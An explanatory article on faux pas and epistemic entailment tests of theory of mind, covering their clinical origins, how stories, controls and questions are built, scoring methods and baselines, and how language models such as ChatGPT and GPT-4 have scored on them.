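# Faux Pas and Epistemic Entailment Tests of Social Reasoning in Language Models

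## What the two kinds of test ask

Faux pas tests and epistemic entailment tests both check whether a language model can keep track of what other people know and believe. A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text or answer questions about it. In a faux pas test, the model receives a short story in which somebody makes a hurtful remark without knowing why it will hurt, and then answers questions about the story. In an epistemic entailment test, the model receives two sentences about what people know or think and decides whether one follows from the other.

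Clinical psychologists developed the faux pas test to study social understanding in children, including autistic children. Epistemic entailment tests come from philosophical logic and a standard task in natural language processing. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on the same 15 language models in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

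Both tests are meant to measure what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, intentions and feelings to others and to reason from them. Philosophers often call it folk psychology. People use this ability constantly, mostly without noticing, as when someone lowers their voice because the person they are talking about may be in the next room.

It is hard to test whether someone can work out what another person believes, because most everyday beliefs are true. Suppose a child predicts that a woman will look for her keys in the drawer, where they are. The child may have worked out what the woman believes, or may have thought only about where the keys are. To tell which, an examiner needs a case in which somebody's belief is false. The false-belief test supplies one by telling a story in which a character misses an event, then asking what that character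 will believe or do. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the test in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used Wimmer and Perner's puppet-play method in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, the study that gave the test its best-known form.

In that version, Sally has a basket and Anne has a box. Sally hides a marble in the basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back?

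Sally will look in the basket, since she did not see Anne move the marble. A child who answers "in the box" has given the marble's real location, which the child knows and Sally does not. The examiner also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. If a child gets the question about Sally wrong and has also forgotten where the marble started, the cause may be poor memory or attention, so the wrong answer is only weak evidence about whether the child understands belief.

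Researchers have varied the story in several ways. In one variant, a character sees a container with a misleading label and forms a false belief about its contents. Another asks where Anne thinks Sally will look, which is a question about a belief about a belief. All of these stories state nearly everything needed for the answer, including who was in the room, who left and what moved. They don't involve anyone's feelings, and Sally's mistake harms no one.

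### What makes a remark a faux pas

A faux pas, French for "false step", is a remark that unintentionally hurts or embarrasses a listener because the speaker did not know, or had forgotten, some key piece of information. If the speaker had that information in mind, the remark would simply be rude. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* defines a faux pas in similar terms.

Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, illustrate the idea with a guest at somebody's home. The guest tells the hosts that they like all cakes except apple pie. The hosts have baked an apple pie for the visit, and the guest has no idea. (The clinical test contains an older version of this scene, about a girl and her uncle.)

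Nothing in the guest's words is offensive. Had the hosts baked a cheesecake, the same sentence would have been harmless small talk, perhaps even a compliment. A reader therefore cannot find the faux pas by scanning the story for insults. The reader has to put the remark together with a fact from elsewhere in the story, and then work out two states of mind that the story may never mention:

- **What the speaker does not know.** The guest is unaware that there is an apple pie in the kitchen.
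- **What the listener feels.** The hosts, who went to some trouble, are likely to be disappointed or embarrassed.

*What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of clinical measures of this kind of reasoning, describes the speaker's lack of awareness as a cognitive mental state and the listener's upset as an affective, or emotional, one. A reader can get just one of them wrong. Somebody who misses the hosts' disappointment will see nothing amiss in the conversation, while somebody who notices it but misses the guest's ignorance will mistake a blunder for an insult.

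The belief question is included because of this second error. It asks whether the speaker knew or remembered the key fact, which in this story is that the hosts had made an apple pie. The story need not state the answer explicitly. Readers usually infer it by assuming good intentions. A friendly guest who knew about the pie would have kept quiet, so this guest, who spoke, presumably did not know. That inference is sensible but less certain than the one about Sally, who was out of the room when the marble moved.

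The two characters also differ slightly in what they believe. Sally falsely believes the marble is in the basket, while the guest need not believe anything false about dessert and may not have thought about it. *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)*, the clinical test sheet by Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues (1999), nevertheless labels the question about what the speaker knew the "False Belief Question". Both tests require readers to keep their own knowledge separate from the character's.

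Faux pas stories are generally harder than the Sally and Anne story. Most clinical tests of theory of mind suit a mental age of about four to six, according to Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, whereas psychologists designed the faux pas test for children of seven to eleven. This difficulty makes the faux pas test attractive for testing language models, but it also makes failures harder to interpret. A wrong answer could come from a mistake about what a character knows or feels, or from a different view of what people should say.

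### When one sentence follows from another

Epistemic entailment tests remove most of that social material. They are a kind of natural language inference, in which a person or a program judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the premise that two women are hugging each other and the hypothesis that two women are showing affection. The hypothesis follows from the premise, so the label is "entailment". If a man is running computer code, he cannot be sleeping, so the label is "contradiction". If musicians are performing for us, they may or may not be famous, so the label is "neutral".

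"Follows" has an everyday meaning here. A hug does not logically entail affection, since the two people could be actors on stage. The usual standard, which *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) adopts, is whether people reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This allows readers to use ordinary knowledge of the world, but it also leads to some disagreement. For that paper's dataset, five people judged each of 10,000 items, and about one item in ten had no majority label.

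The line between "contradiction" and "neutral" can be especially hard to draw. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) gives the example of the premise "My dog needs to be walked" and the hypothesis "My dogs need to be walked". One reader may take the premise to mean that the speaker has only one dog, which makes the hypothesis false. Another may think the premise leaves open whether the speaker has more. Shapira, Levy and colleagues took their epistemic entailment items from Cohen's *Exploring RoBERTa's theory of mind through textual entailment* (2021), which avoids this problem by merging the two labels, so that each hypothesis either follows from the premise or does not.

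What makes these items epistemic is their verbs. An epistemic verb is a verb for a state of knowledge or belief, and such verbs come in two sorts:

- **Factive verbs** imply that what follows them is true. If Ann knows that there is milk in the kitchen, then there is milk in the kitchen. Cohen's list also has *understand*, *recognize*, *see*, *remember* and *learn*.
- **Non-factive verbs** carry no such implication. If Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen, she may be wrong. *Believe*, *suspect* and *assume* work the same way.

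An epistemic entailment with one person and one verb tests vocabulary, but it also tests reasoning about minds when one person's state of mind is about another's. Cohen's main example, which involves milk, uses two people and two verbs, then swaps the verbs.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen. | Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen. | Yes |
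| John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen. | John thinks there is milk in the kitchen. | No |
| John thinks that Ann knows there is milk in the kitchen. | Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen. | No |
| John thinks that Ann knows there is milk in the kitchen. | John thinks there is milk in the kitchen. | Yes |

The premise "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk" entails that Ann thinks there is milk, because *know* is factive, meaning that what someone knows must be true. The premise leaves open whether John himself thinks there is milk. He may have finished the carton that morning and know that Ann is mistaken.

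Swapping the verbs gives "John thinks that Ann knows that there is milk." *Think* is non-factive, so John could be wrong about Ann, and nothing follows about her. But it does follow that John believes there is milk, because nobody can know something false. This step relies on closure, the assumption that a person who knows or believes something also knows or believes what follows from it.

The two premises contain the same words, but the correct answers are reversed. A program that checked only which words the premise and hypothesis share could not tell the two cases apart. Neither premise establishes whether there is any milk.

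Entailment items are more closely related to the false-belief test than their dry wording suggests. A child who has understood the Sally and Anne story is in John's position in the table's upper half: the child knows that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, but does not believe it is there. However, the child had to work out Sally's belief from what Sally saw and missed, while an entailment item states Ann's belief outright. A model could therefore do well on entailment items and still be poor at working out from a scene who knows what. Another model might follow the apple pie story easily but make mistakes on a single sentence with two verbs of knowing and thinking.

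Cohen's way of setting out these inferences comes from epistemic logic, a formal system for reasoning about what different people know, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Here *K* means "knows", *B* means "believes", the subscripts *j* and *a* stand for John and Ann, and *m* stands for "there is milk in the kitchen". The premise in the upper half of the table is K<sub>j</sub>(B<sub>a</sub>(m)), and the premise in the lower half is B<sub>j</sub>(K<sub>a</sub>(m)), which swaps *K* and *B* but keeps John and Ann in the same order.

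The labels are less strict than the notation suggests. Cohen sets them by general rules about verbs, and presents those rules as intuitive, or folk, assumptions rather than laws of logic. People sometimes fail to draw conclusions from what they believe, which breaks closure. They also say they "remember" things that never happened, although *remember* is on the factive list. The labels record what a competent speaker would ordinarily conclude, so a model that occasionally departs from them may understand the verbs but read them too literally.

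### Scores and the most-frequent-answer baseline

The simplest score for either test is the question-level score, the share of questions answered correctly. An entailment item is one question, so this is the share of items the model labels correctly. A faux pas story comes with several questions, and a model that answers three out of four correctly gets credit for three, even if it misses the belief question. Researchers therefore also use a story-level score, the share of stories for which the model answers every question correctly.

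A score means little unless we know what a model could score without reading the questions. On questions with two possible answers, random guessing scores about 50 percent, but always giving the most common correct answer often scores higher. The score from always giving that answer is called the most-frequent-answer baseline. If 63 out of 100 entailment items have the same label, a program that always prints that label scores 63 percent.

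A program can score well on faux pas stories by giving fixed replies. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, the correct answer to whether somebody said something they should not have said is always "yes", and the correct answer to whether the speaker knew is always "no". A program that always gave those two answers would get full marks on both questions. Test writers can add control stories, built like faux pas stories but containing no faux pas, so that "yes" is sometimes wrong.

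In the tests that Shapira, Levy and colleagues ran, the baseline is 63 percent on the entailment items. On the faux pas test, it is 55 percent for single questions and 30 percent for whole stories. A model that scores 60 percent on the entailment items is therefore above the 50 percent expected from coin flips but below the baseline, which a program can reach without processing the sentences.

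## Writing faux pas stories, control stories and questions

A faux pas story must tell the reader a fact that one character, the speaker, does not know. The speaker must then make a remark that would be harmless if the fact were different, and the remark must hurt or embarrass someone who hears it.

The child test by Baron-Cohen and colleagues does this in a few short sentences. In one story, James gives Richard a toy airplane for his birthday. A few months later they are playing with it and James drops it. Richard tells him not to worry, adding that he never liked the toy anyway and that somebody gave it to him for his birthday. The opening sentence establishes that the toy came from James, and the gap of a few months makes it believable that Richard has forgotten. The remark would comfort almost anyone else who had dropped the toy, but it can hurt James because the toy was his gift.

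### Showing that the speaker does not know

Readers of the ten faux pas stories in the child test have to infer that the speaker is unaware of something, because none of the stories states it. In one story, Becky comes into class late, after the teacher has announced that a boy is seriously ill, and makes a joke about sick people. In another, Joe tells Peter that the new boy looks weird while the new boy is inside a toilet cubicle. In a third, Tim spills his coffee in a restaurant and asks another customer to mop it up. The customer is standing by the cash desk, so Tim could easily mistake him for a waiter. Readers can work out the speaker's ignorance by keeping track of where each person was and what they could see, much as they do in the story of Sally and her marble.

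Sometimes the scene alone does not show that the speaker made an innocent mistake. Helen's mother invites Nicky to a surprise party for Helen and asks her to keep it secret. The day before the party, Nicky mentions it to Helen. Nicky knew about the surprise, so the reader has to assume, as with the apple pie, that she meant well and had forgotten. The only evidence that she forgot is that she spoke. In this story and the airplane story, the belief question uses "remember", while most of the others use "know". A cautious reader could fairly answer that the story does not establish whether Nicky remembered. Later experiments with models vary how likely the speaker is to have known.

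A writer can check a draft by removing the fact and rereading the remark, which should then be harmless. Some of the clinical stories fail this check. Claire says she hates dinner ladies (the women who serve lunch in British schools) and that they are horrible, in front of a boy whose mother is one. She would have insulted a whole occupation even if his mother had a different job. Joe's comment about the new boy is unkind whoever is listening, and Lisa tells her best friend that her curtains are horrible. A program that only looked for rude words could flag these three stories without working out what anybody knew.

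### What each question is for

After a faux pas story, the examiner asks up to four questions in a fixed order. The detection question is whether anyone said something they should not have said, and the identification question is what that was. The comprehension question concerns a plain fact, such as what James gave Richard. The belief question, asked last, is whether Richard remembered that James had given him the airplane.

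A person can get the first question right for the wrong reason. Stone and Baron-Cohen (1998), in *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)*, illustrate this with answers from patients with brain damage. In one story, a neighbour meets a small girl with short hair and calls her a little boy. A patient with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, objected that the neighbour should not have called the girl little, because children like to feel grown up. The patient picked out the right remark but missed that the faux pas was calling a girl a boy.

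The comprehension question shows when someone has not followed the story. One patient with frontal damage thought that the surprise party was for Sarah, the friend who reveals the secret in the adult version. The patient concluded that Helen was upset because her husband was throwing a party for another woman, and wondered about an affair. This explanation of Helen's feelings makes sense but rests on a misremembered fact, so it is poor evidence of a problem with theory of mind.

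The belief question tests whether a respondent can tell a slip from an insult. A patient with a brain injury who heard the restaurant story thought Tim was ordering an equal onto his knees. The patient recognised the offence but missed that Tim had mistaken a customer for a member of staff.

The adult version has eight questions. Besides the detection and belief questions, the examiner asks who made the remark, why they shouldn't have made it, why they did and how the other person felt, followed by two comprehension questions. The question about feelings covers the listener's hurt, which none of the child test's four questions directly addresses. It may not be very demanding, though. Stone and Baron-Cohen's scoring notes describe patients with severe brain injuries who misunderstood the speaker's intention but still answered the feelings question correctly every time.

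### A story and its control, sentence by sentence

The child test pairs each faux pas story with a control story that has a similar setting and plot, so that people can't pass by always saying yes. The invented pair in the following table works the same way.

| Faux pas story | Control story | What the sentence does |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's father painted the picture that hangs in the café where she works. | Same sentence | Gives the reader the key fact |
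| One morning Leo came in for the first time. | Same sentence | Gives a reason to think that Leo lacks the fact |
| He looked around while Priya made his coffee. | Same sentence | Puts Priya within earshot |
| "That picture is a bit gloomy," he said. | "That corner is a bit gloomy," he said. | Makes the remark, which touches the key fact only in the faux pas story |
| "Do you take sugar?" asked Priya. | Same sentence | Changes the subject after the faux pas; continues an ordinary chat in the control |

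In the faux pas story, the answer to the detection question is yes, and the answer to the identification question is the remark about the picture. A suitable comprehension question is "Who painted the picture?" The belief question is "Did Leo know that Priya's father had painted it?", and the answer is presumably no. In the control story, the answer to the detection question is no, but the comprehension and belief answers are the same.

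Leo is equally ignorant in both versions, so his ignorance cannot explain why only the first is a faux pas. One of the clinical control stories has the same design. Amy arrives late, after the teacher has told the class that George is seriously ill, and says that she has been to the dentist. She is as ignorant about George as Becky is about her own classmate, but she offends nobody.

If a test contained only such pairs, "no" would always be the right answer to the belief question, so some controls need a speaker who knows the fact. The child test has several, including one in which a neighbour accepts a fruit pie and says how much he likes fruit pies.

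Both versions of the café story end with the same line so that a reader can't spot the faux pas version from the ending alone. People often cover an awkward moment by changing the subject, and in many of the clinical stories someone does this by offering tea or proposing a game of football. Baron-Cohen and colleagues kept the offer of tea and the football in the matching controls.

Some of the story pairs are less carefully matched for tone. Joe says that the new boy looks weird, and in the control Sam says that the new boy looks cool. Lisa calls the curtains horrible, while her counterpart in the control says that her friend's new rug is just like her own. Anyone could get these pairs right by judging how friendly the remark sounds. Changing "picture" to "corner" avoids this, since Leo is mildly critical in both versions.

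The clinical controls also contain some errors. In one story, the class enters a poetry competition, but the comprehension question is about a story competition. In another, Simon gives Robert a toy car, but the belief question is whether Simon knew that Robert had given it to him. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg list "yes" as the expected answer, although Robert gave Simon nothing. A child listening to the story may not notice the swapped names, but a language model that read the question literally could answer "no" and lose credit for the whole story.

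### Asking what was wrong when nothing was

The identification question, "What did they say that they should not have said?", causes a different problem after a control story. It has a built-in assumption, which linguists call a presupposition, that somebody said something wrong, but in a control story nobody did.

This rarely matters in the clinic. If a child says nobody spoke out of turn, the examiner skips the identification question and asks the comprehension question. Stone and Baron-Cohen treat the "who" question in the adult version similarly, and give a point for each control story after which the person did not have to answer it. *Examining differences in cognitive and affective theory of mind* describes a German version in which, after a control story, the examiner asks one question about whether there was a faux pas and two about comprehension.

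Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg asked every model all four questions after every story. For control stories, the expected answer to the identification question was that it did not apply. Most of the models instead quoted an arbitrary line from the story or made one up, and some did this even after correctly answering that nobody had said anything wrong.

ChatGPT was the exception and replied that nothing in the story seemed inappropriate. The researchers later traced this advantage to the website they used, which kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation and so helped ChatGPT stay consistent. Rejecting a false assumption is a different ability from tracking what a character knows, so a low score on control stories may show only that a model goes along with the questioner's assumptions.

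### The clinical test and how people score on it

Valerie Stone, Simon Baron-Cohen and Robert Knight published the adult version in 1998. According to Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, it was meant to test adults with damage to the frontal lobes of the brain. The child version followed in 1999 and was meant to help identify autism, including Asperger syndrome, which was then a separate diagnosis. The children's stories seem to have been written first, however, since Stone and Baron-Cohen describe the adult version as roughly based on them.

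Both versions have ten faux pas stories and ten controls, and the plots overlap. In the adult version, Richard's airplane becomes a crystal bowl that a bride received as a wedding present, and the dinner lady becomes a lawyer. The adult controls, however, are mostly separate stories about small setbacks, such as a shop being out of a shirt in the right size or a barber cutting a man's hair too short. They help identify readers who assume that any disappointed character is the victim of a faux pas. But they differ from the faux pas stories in so many ways that it is hard to tell why someone gets one right and the other wrong.

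The child test separated the groups as intended. *Same or different?* recounts that typically developing children between seven and eleven improved with age, and that girls did better than boys. Autistic children recognised fewer faux pas, even when compared only with boys. The groups did about equally well on control stories, so trouble following stories is unlikely to explain the difference.

Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg take their human baseline from the same 1999 study. Typically developing children aged nine to eleven averaged a story-level score of 8.2 out of 10 on the faux pas stories, with a standard deviation of 1.56. A model that missed three stories would therefore still be within the normal range for a ten-year-old.

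People's scores on the faux pas test are fairly stable. *Empathy through the Pandemic* cites an internal consistency of 0.91, where 1 would mean that people's results on different parts of the test agreed perfectly. It also cites a reliability of 0.83 when people retook the test after three months, so the test ranks people in much the same way each time. These figures do not establish which ability the test measures, and Stone and colleagues (2003) list it among tasks that measure more than one kind of reasoning about minds.

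Healthy adults tend to score near the top. *Social cognition impairment in genetic frontotemporal dementia within the GENFI cohort*, a study of an inherited brain disease, included 245 healthy adults for comparison. They averaged 35.1 points out of 40, with individual scores ranging from 19 to 40. Scores below 26 were outside the normal range. Scores fell slightly with age and rose slightly with education.

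The control stories are easier still. *Normal Performance in Non-Visual Social Cognition Tasks in Women with Turner Syndrome* reports that women with and without Turner syndrome, a genetic condition, did equally well on the test. Overall, they answered 99 percent of the faux pas questions correctly after control stories and 85 percent after stories with a faux pas. Researchers call this bunching of scores near the maximum a ceiling effect. It is not a major problem in a clinic, where the aim is to identify people with serious difficulties, but it leaves little room to show that a model is better than a typical adult.

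Culture also matters. The GENFI researchers gave the test in eight languages and found significant differences between the healthy groups, even after allowing for age, sex and education. These could reflect the quality of the translations or real differences in what people consider rude. The child test also has British details, such as dinner ladies and rounders (a relative of baseball). The Autism Research Centre's *Faux Pas Test (Child)* page offers translations into Arabic, French, Italian and Argentine Spanish, among others. An average from one country's children is a rough guide to how people elsewhere would do, and an even rougher pass mark for a model trained on text from all over the world.

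### Asking models to write the stories

Twenty stories are very few for testing a computer program, and the clinical ones have been in print since the 1990s. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg tried to get more by asking four language models to write them. They gave the models a definition of a faux pas and two clinical stories with their matching controls, then asked for ten new faux pas stories and ten new controls on varied topics. Each faux pas story had to contain an offending sentence that could be quoted, and the faux pas had to result from something a character did not know or remember. The controls had to resemble the faux pas stories closely enough to be confusing.

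Two of the researchers, one of them a clinical psychologist, judged the results. ChatGPT produced eight faux pas stories and made the speaker's ignorance explicit in all of them. In one, a woman at a dinner party calls another woman the most annoying person she has ever met, "not realizing that the woman was one of the guests". GPT-3, a slightly older model from the same company, wrote twenty coherent stories, but none contained a faux pas. The larger of two models from Google's Flan-T5 family produced a few coherent fragments, and the smaller produced nothing that counted as a story. The experiment dates from 2023, and the best models of 2026 write far better.

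A faux pas story is a poor test if it states the speaker's ignorance outright. If the story says that the speaker did not realize the woman was a guest, a model can answer "no" to the belief question by finding that phrase, without working out who was in the room or what the speaker could see. The phrase also reveals the answer to the detection question, because writers have little reason to mention what a character failed to realize unless it is about to cause trouble. ChatGPT's matching control story omits the phrase, and the speaker calls the woman very helpful. The researchers found all of ChatGPT's control stories too simple because the remarks are plainly positive or neutral, although a few of the clinical controls have the same fault.

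The researchers also asked for rewrites that left the speaker's ignorance implicit. The stories came back either unchanged or without the sentence that showed this ignorance. That sentence also established that the guest was there, so without it the speaker is merely gossiping about someone absent. A human writer would have to bring the guest into the room some other way, perhaps by having her arrive while the speaker's back was turned.

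GPT-3's stories went wrong at an earlier stage. In one, Sara tells Emily not to worry about the price of a dress because Emily's parents are rich, and Emily is embarrassed because she had forgotten that they were wealthy. In another, a grandmother says that John's father was never good at mathematics, and John is embarrassed because he had forgotten this. Both stories contain the elements of a faux pas story, a tactless remark, forgetting and embarrassment, but the listener is the one who forgets. The speaker in each story knows what she is saying, so the offence can't have come from something she didn't know.

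### The FauxPas-EAI set

The researchers corrected some of the generated stories by hand and released them. Shapira, Levy and colleagues used the resulting collection, FauxPas-EAI. It has 22 faux pas stories and 22 matching controls, each with the usual four questions, for a total of 176. Experts wrote most of the stories, and only a small part began as ChatGPT drafts. Shapira, Levy and colleagues compared the models with the most-frequent-answer baseline rather than with people who had taken the same test, so there is no human score equivalent to the children's 8.2.

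Some of the stories are more demanding than the clinical ones. In one, Jeff sinks into a couch in the lobby after a job interview. His two interviewers, both executives, come out, and one of them, Sarah, says that he could have asked for much more money and that they should quickly offer him the salary he named. Her colleague then notices Jeff and says goodbye to him. Sarah clearly should not have said this and did not know that Jeff was there. But her remark gives Jeff valuable information, probably at the company's expense. The story tests whether a reader can follow who knows what, but it stretches the definition of a faux pas as a remark that hurts or embarrasses the listener.

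In another story, Abby wants to write like her father, who publishes short stories in the newspaper, so she joins a writing class. The teacher, David, says he will show the class bad and good examples. He shows them a story by Abby's father, then says he will "now" show them a good example by somebody else. David never explicitly criticises the father's story, so the reader has to infer from "now" that it was the bad example, and remember that Abby is the author's daughter. A model that misses this faux pas may have understood that David did not know about Abby's father but failed to notice the insult.

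## Scoring the answers to faux pas tests, and what models have scored

The same answers to a faux pas test can earn very different scores, depending on the scoring method. Suppose a model answers every question about the café story correctly except the belief question, where it says Leo knew that Priya's father had painted the gloomy picture. The model has mistaken an innocent slip for an insult, yet it scores 75 percent if each question is marked separately, and zero if it must answer every question about a story correctly to get credit. It would get full marks on a multiple-choice test that asked only which sentence was inappropriate.

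In the German version of the adult test, a respondent who detects the faux pas gets one point for each correct answer to six questions, so ten stories are worth up to 60 points. A respondent who misses the faux pas gets nothing for that story, even if they correctly answer that Leo did not know about the painter. A respondent therefore loses six points for overlooking the remark but only one for misjudging what the speaker knew.

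Examiners must also choose whether to let a model write freely and have experts judge the result, require a "yes" or "no", or offer a list of options. Free answers are closest to what happens in a clinic, but they proved hard to mark.

### Answers that persuade without answering

Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg first gave 14 models the 20 clinical stories and asked only the detection question, with free-form answers. Two of the researchers marked the replies separately and then together. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on 82 to 100 percent of the judgments.

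ChatGPT's replies were the hardest to score. Some contained both the correct answer and the opposite one, with plausible reasons for each and no final decision. A marker who already knows the right answer can easily find it in such a reply and give credit for it. The researchers connect this with the ELIZA effect, the tendency to believe that a machine understands because its replies sound intelligent. ELIZA, a chat program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, mostly turned people's statements into questions, yet some users felt that it understood them.

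To measure the effect, the researchers checked whether each reply contained the correct answer, even alongside a wrong one, and whether it was coherent. They also checked whether it was persuasive, meaning that it offered reasons or relevant details beyond a bare "yes" or "no". Finally, they checked whether it hedged, with phrases such as "difficult to say for sure", and whether it sounded like a person, with phrases such as "I think".

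ChatGPT's replies contained the correct answer for 18 of the 20 stories, and all 20 replies were coherent, persuasive, hedged and human-sounding. GPT-3's replies contained the correct answer for 16 stories and never hedged. The researchers rated all 20 replies from T5-11b, an older Google model, as persuasive, but only ten contained the correct answer, so persuasiveness is weak evidence that a reply is correct.

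Shapira, Levy and colleagues suggest that newer chat models hedge because developers train them to avoid overconfidence. The models often list several possibilities without choosing one, and readers who expect a good answer may then notice the right possibility and ignore the rest.

Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg therefore repeated the test, this time telling the models to answer "yes" or "no" without explanation and to choose the more probable answer if in doubt. A program can mark such replies, which saves the experts' time and prevents lenient marking.

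The change affected the best models less than the warning about ELIZA might suggest. On the question of whether anyone had said something wrong, ChatGPT fell from 18 correct answers to 16, and GPT-3 fell from 16 to 15. The weaker Flan-T5-large rose from 2 to 9, presumably because a model that writes poorly can still produce a single word. But forced answers hide reasonable doubt, such as whether Nicky had really forgotten that the party was a surprise.

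### Fourteen models on the clinical stories

The researchers used the stricter instruction and asked all four questions about each story. Only six of the 14 models answered all four correctly for even one story. The table gives their scores out of ten. The first five columns of figures are for the faux pas stories, and the last is for the controls.

| Model | Detection | Identification | Comprehension | Belief | All four right, faux pas | All four right, control |
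|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 5 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-large | 9 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| T5-11b | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The models' best story-level score on the faux pas stories was 0.4, or four stories out of ten. That is about 2.7 standard deviations below the average for children aged nine to eleven, which was 8.2 out of ten.

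The table is much less useful for ranking the models. Flan-T5-xxl beat ChatGPT by one story, and with ten stories, a model that scores four could have a true success rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg also say that the test has enough stories to show that a model does poorly but too few to determine which model is better.

The detection column shows why a test needs control stories. Flan-T5-large detected nine of the ten faux pas, more than any other model, but it got the detection question wrong for every control story. This is consistent with answering "yes" almost regardless of the story. ChatGPT detected only six faux pas but never reported one in a control story. A researcher who used only the faux pas stories would have concluded that Flan-T5-large was much better than ChatGPT at detecting faux pas.

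Five of the six models scored zero on whole control stories, partly because all five failed the identification question after every control story. An examiner in a clinic would have skipped that question.

After the ten control stories, GPT-3 answered every detection and comprehension question correctly, and seven of the ten belief questions. Without the identification question, it would have scored seven out of ten on whole control stories instead of zero, and Flan-T5-xxl would have scored between six and eight. Flan-T5-large and T5-11b would still have scored zero, because they also failed every detection question. A score of zero could therefore mean either that a model went along with the misleading identification question or that it reported a faux pas in every story.

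### From single questions to whole stories

ChatGPT answered 30 of the 40 questions about faux pas stories correctly, or 75 percent, but it got all four questions right for only three of the ten stories. If a model has the same chance *p* of answering each question correctly, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all four right is *p*<sup>4</sup>. For *p* = 0.75, this is about 0.32, close to ChatGPT's actual 0.3. To match the children's 82 percent on whole stories, such a model would need to answer about 95 percent of the questions correctly.

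Easy questions can also inflate a question-level score. ChatGPT correctly answered every comprehension question but only two-thirds of the questions in the other three categories.

The main argument for scoring whole stories is that it reduces the credit given for lucky guesses. Someone who answers four yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin will get half right on average, but all four right only one time in 16. Shapira, Levy and colleagues recommend pairing hard questions with easy ones and requiring correct answers to both. They used a joint score of this kind for FauxPas-EAI, the set of 44 stories and 176 questions.

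The study's headline result is that GPT-4 had a story-level score of 27 percent on FauxPas-EAI, below the most-frequent-answer baseline of 30 percent. By question, GPT-4 scored 74 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 73 percent, according to figures that Holl-Etten and colleagues quote from the study. Both scores are above the question-level baseline of 55 percent, so the headline result doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 would have done better by ignoring the stories.

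GPT-4's question-level and story-level scores are consistent with each other, as ChatGPT's are. If GPT-4 had a 74 percent chance of answering each of the four questions correctly, independently of the others, it would answer all four correctly in about 30 percent of stories (0.74<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.30). Its actual score of 27 percent is close to that, so it is not a sign of some further weakness.

The gap between 27 and 30 percent is also only about one story, since GPT-4 got 12 of the 44 completely right and the baseline corresponds to about 13. If we treat the 44 stories as a sample of those that could have been on the test, the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4's score is roughly 16 to 42 percent. The baseline is well inside that range, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

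GPT-4 answered about 130 of 176 questions correctly, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 67 to 80 percent. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because questions about the same story are not fully independent, but it is still far above the 55 percent that fixed replies scored. GPT-4 was clearly better than fixed replies at answering single questions, but the test had too few stories to show whether it was better at getting every question about a story right.

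The baseline of fixed replies completes 30 percent of stories, while independent answers that each had a 55 percent chance of being right would complete only about 9 percent. The baseline completes more because its successes are clustered, since a set of replies that fits one story tends to fit others of the same type. GPT-4's mistakes were more spread out, with about 46 wrong answers across 32 failed stories, or fewer than one and a half per story.

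The story-level score does not show which questions a model got wrong. FauxPas-EAI also asks the identification question after each of its 22 control stories, and a model that failed only those 22 questions would score 87.5 percent by question but 50 percent by story, even though it never misjudged what a character knew. A low story-level score is therefore a reason to look at the separate questions before drawing a conclusion about theory of mind.

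### Results published since 2023

Later studies report higher scores, but their tests differ in several ways from the ones above. Holl-Etten and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the German version of the adult test, in German and English. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) included multiple-choice faux pas tasks in much larger collections of theory of mind questions.

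| | Holl-Etten and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories in the score | 9 | 140 | 127 |
| Scored questions per story | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Form of answer | Open, marked by two raters | Multiple choice, often yes or no | Choice of four options |
| Human comparison | 95%, from 59 adults in an earlier study | 80.4%, from 20 graduate students | No separate group took the test |
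| Model results | GPT-4: 92% | GPT-4: 77% in Chinese, 72% in English | Mostly 80–95% on a group of tasks that includes faux pas |
| Control stories | In the test but not in the score | No separate score | None described |

None of these percentages is a story-level score, so they cannot be compared directly with the children's 82 percent or with GPT-4's 27 percent on FauxPas-EAI.

#### ChatGPT on the German version

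Holl-Etten and colleagues published their study in January 2026 but collected the answers in November 2023, so their results describe GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as they were then. They asked each model each question ten times in each language, and two people scored the replies using the clinical manual.

The models' replies to one faux pas story were missing because of a technical error, which left nine stories and a maximum of 54 points instead of 60. GPT-4 averaged 49.6 points in English and 49.5 in German, or 92 percent in both. GPT-3.5 scored 84 percent in English and 80 percent in German. For comparison, 59 neurotypical adults in an earlier study averaged 95 percent, and 59 adults with some autistic traits, but below the level for a diagnosis, averaged 89 percent.

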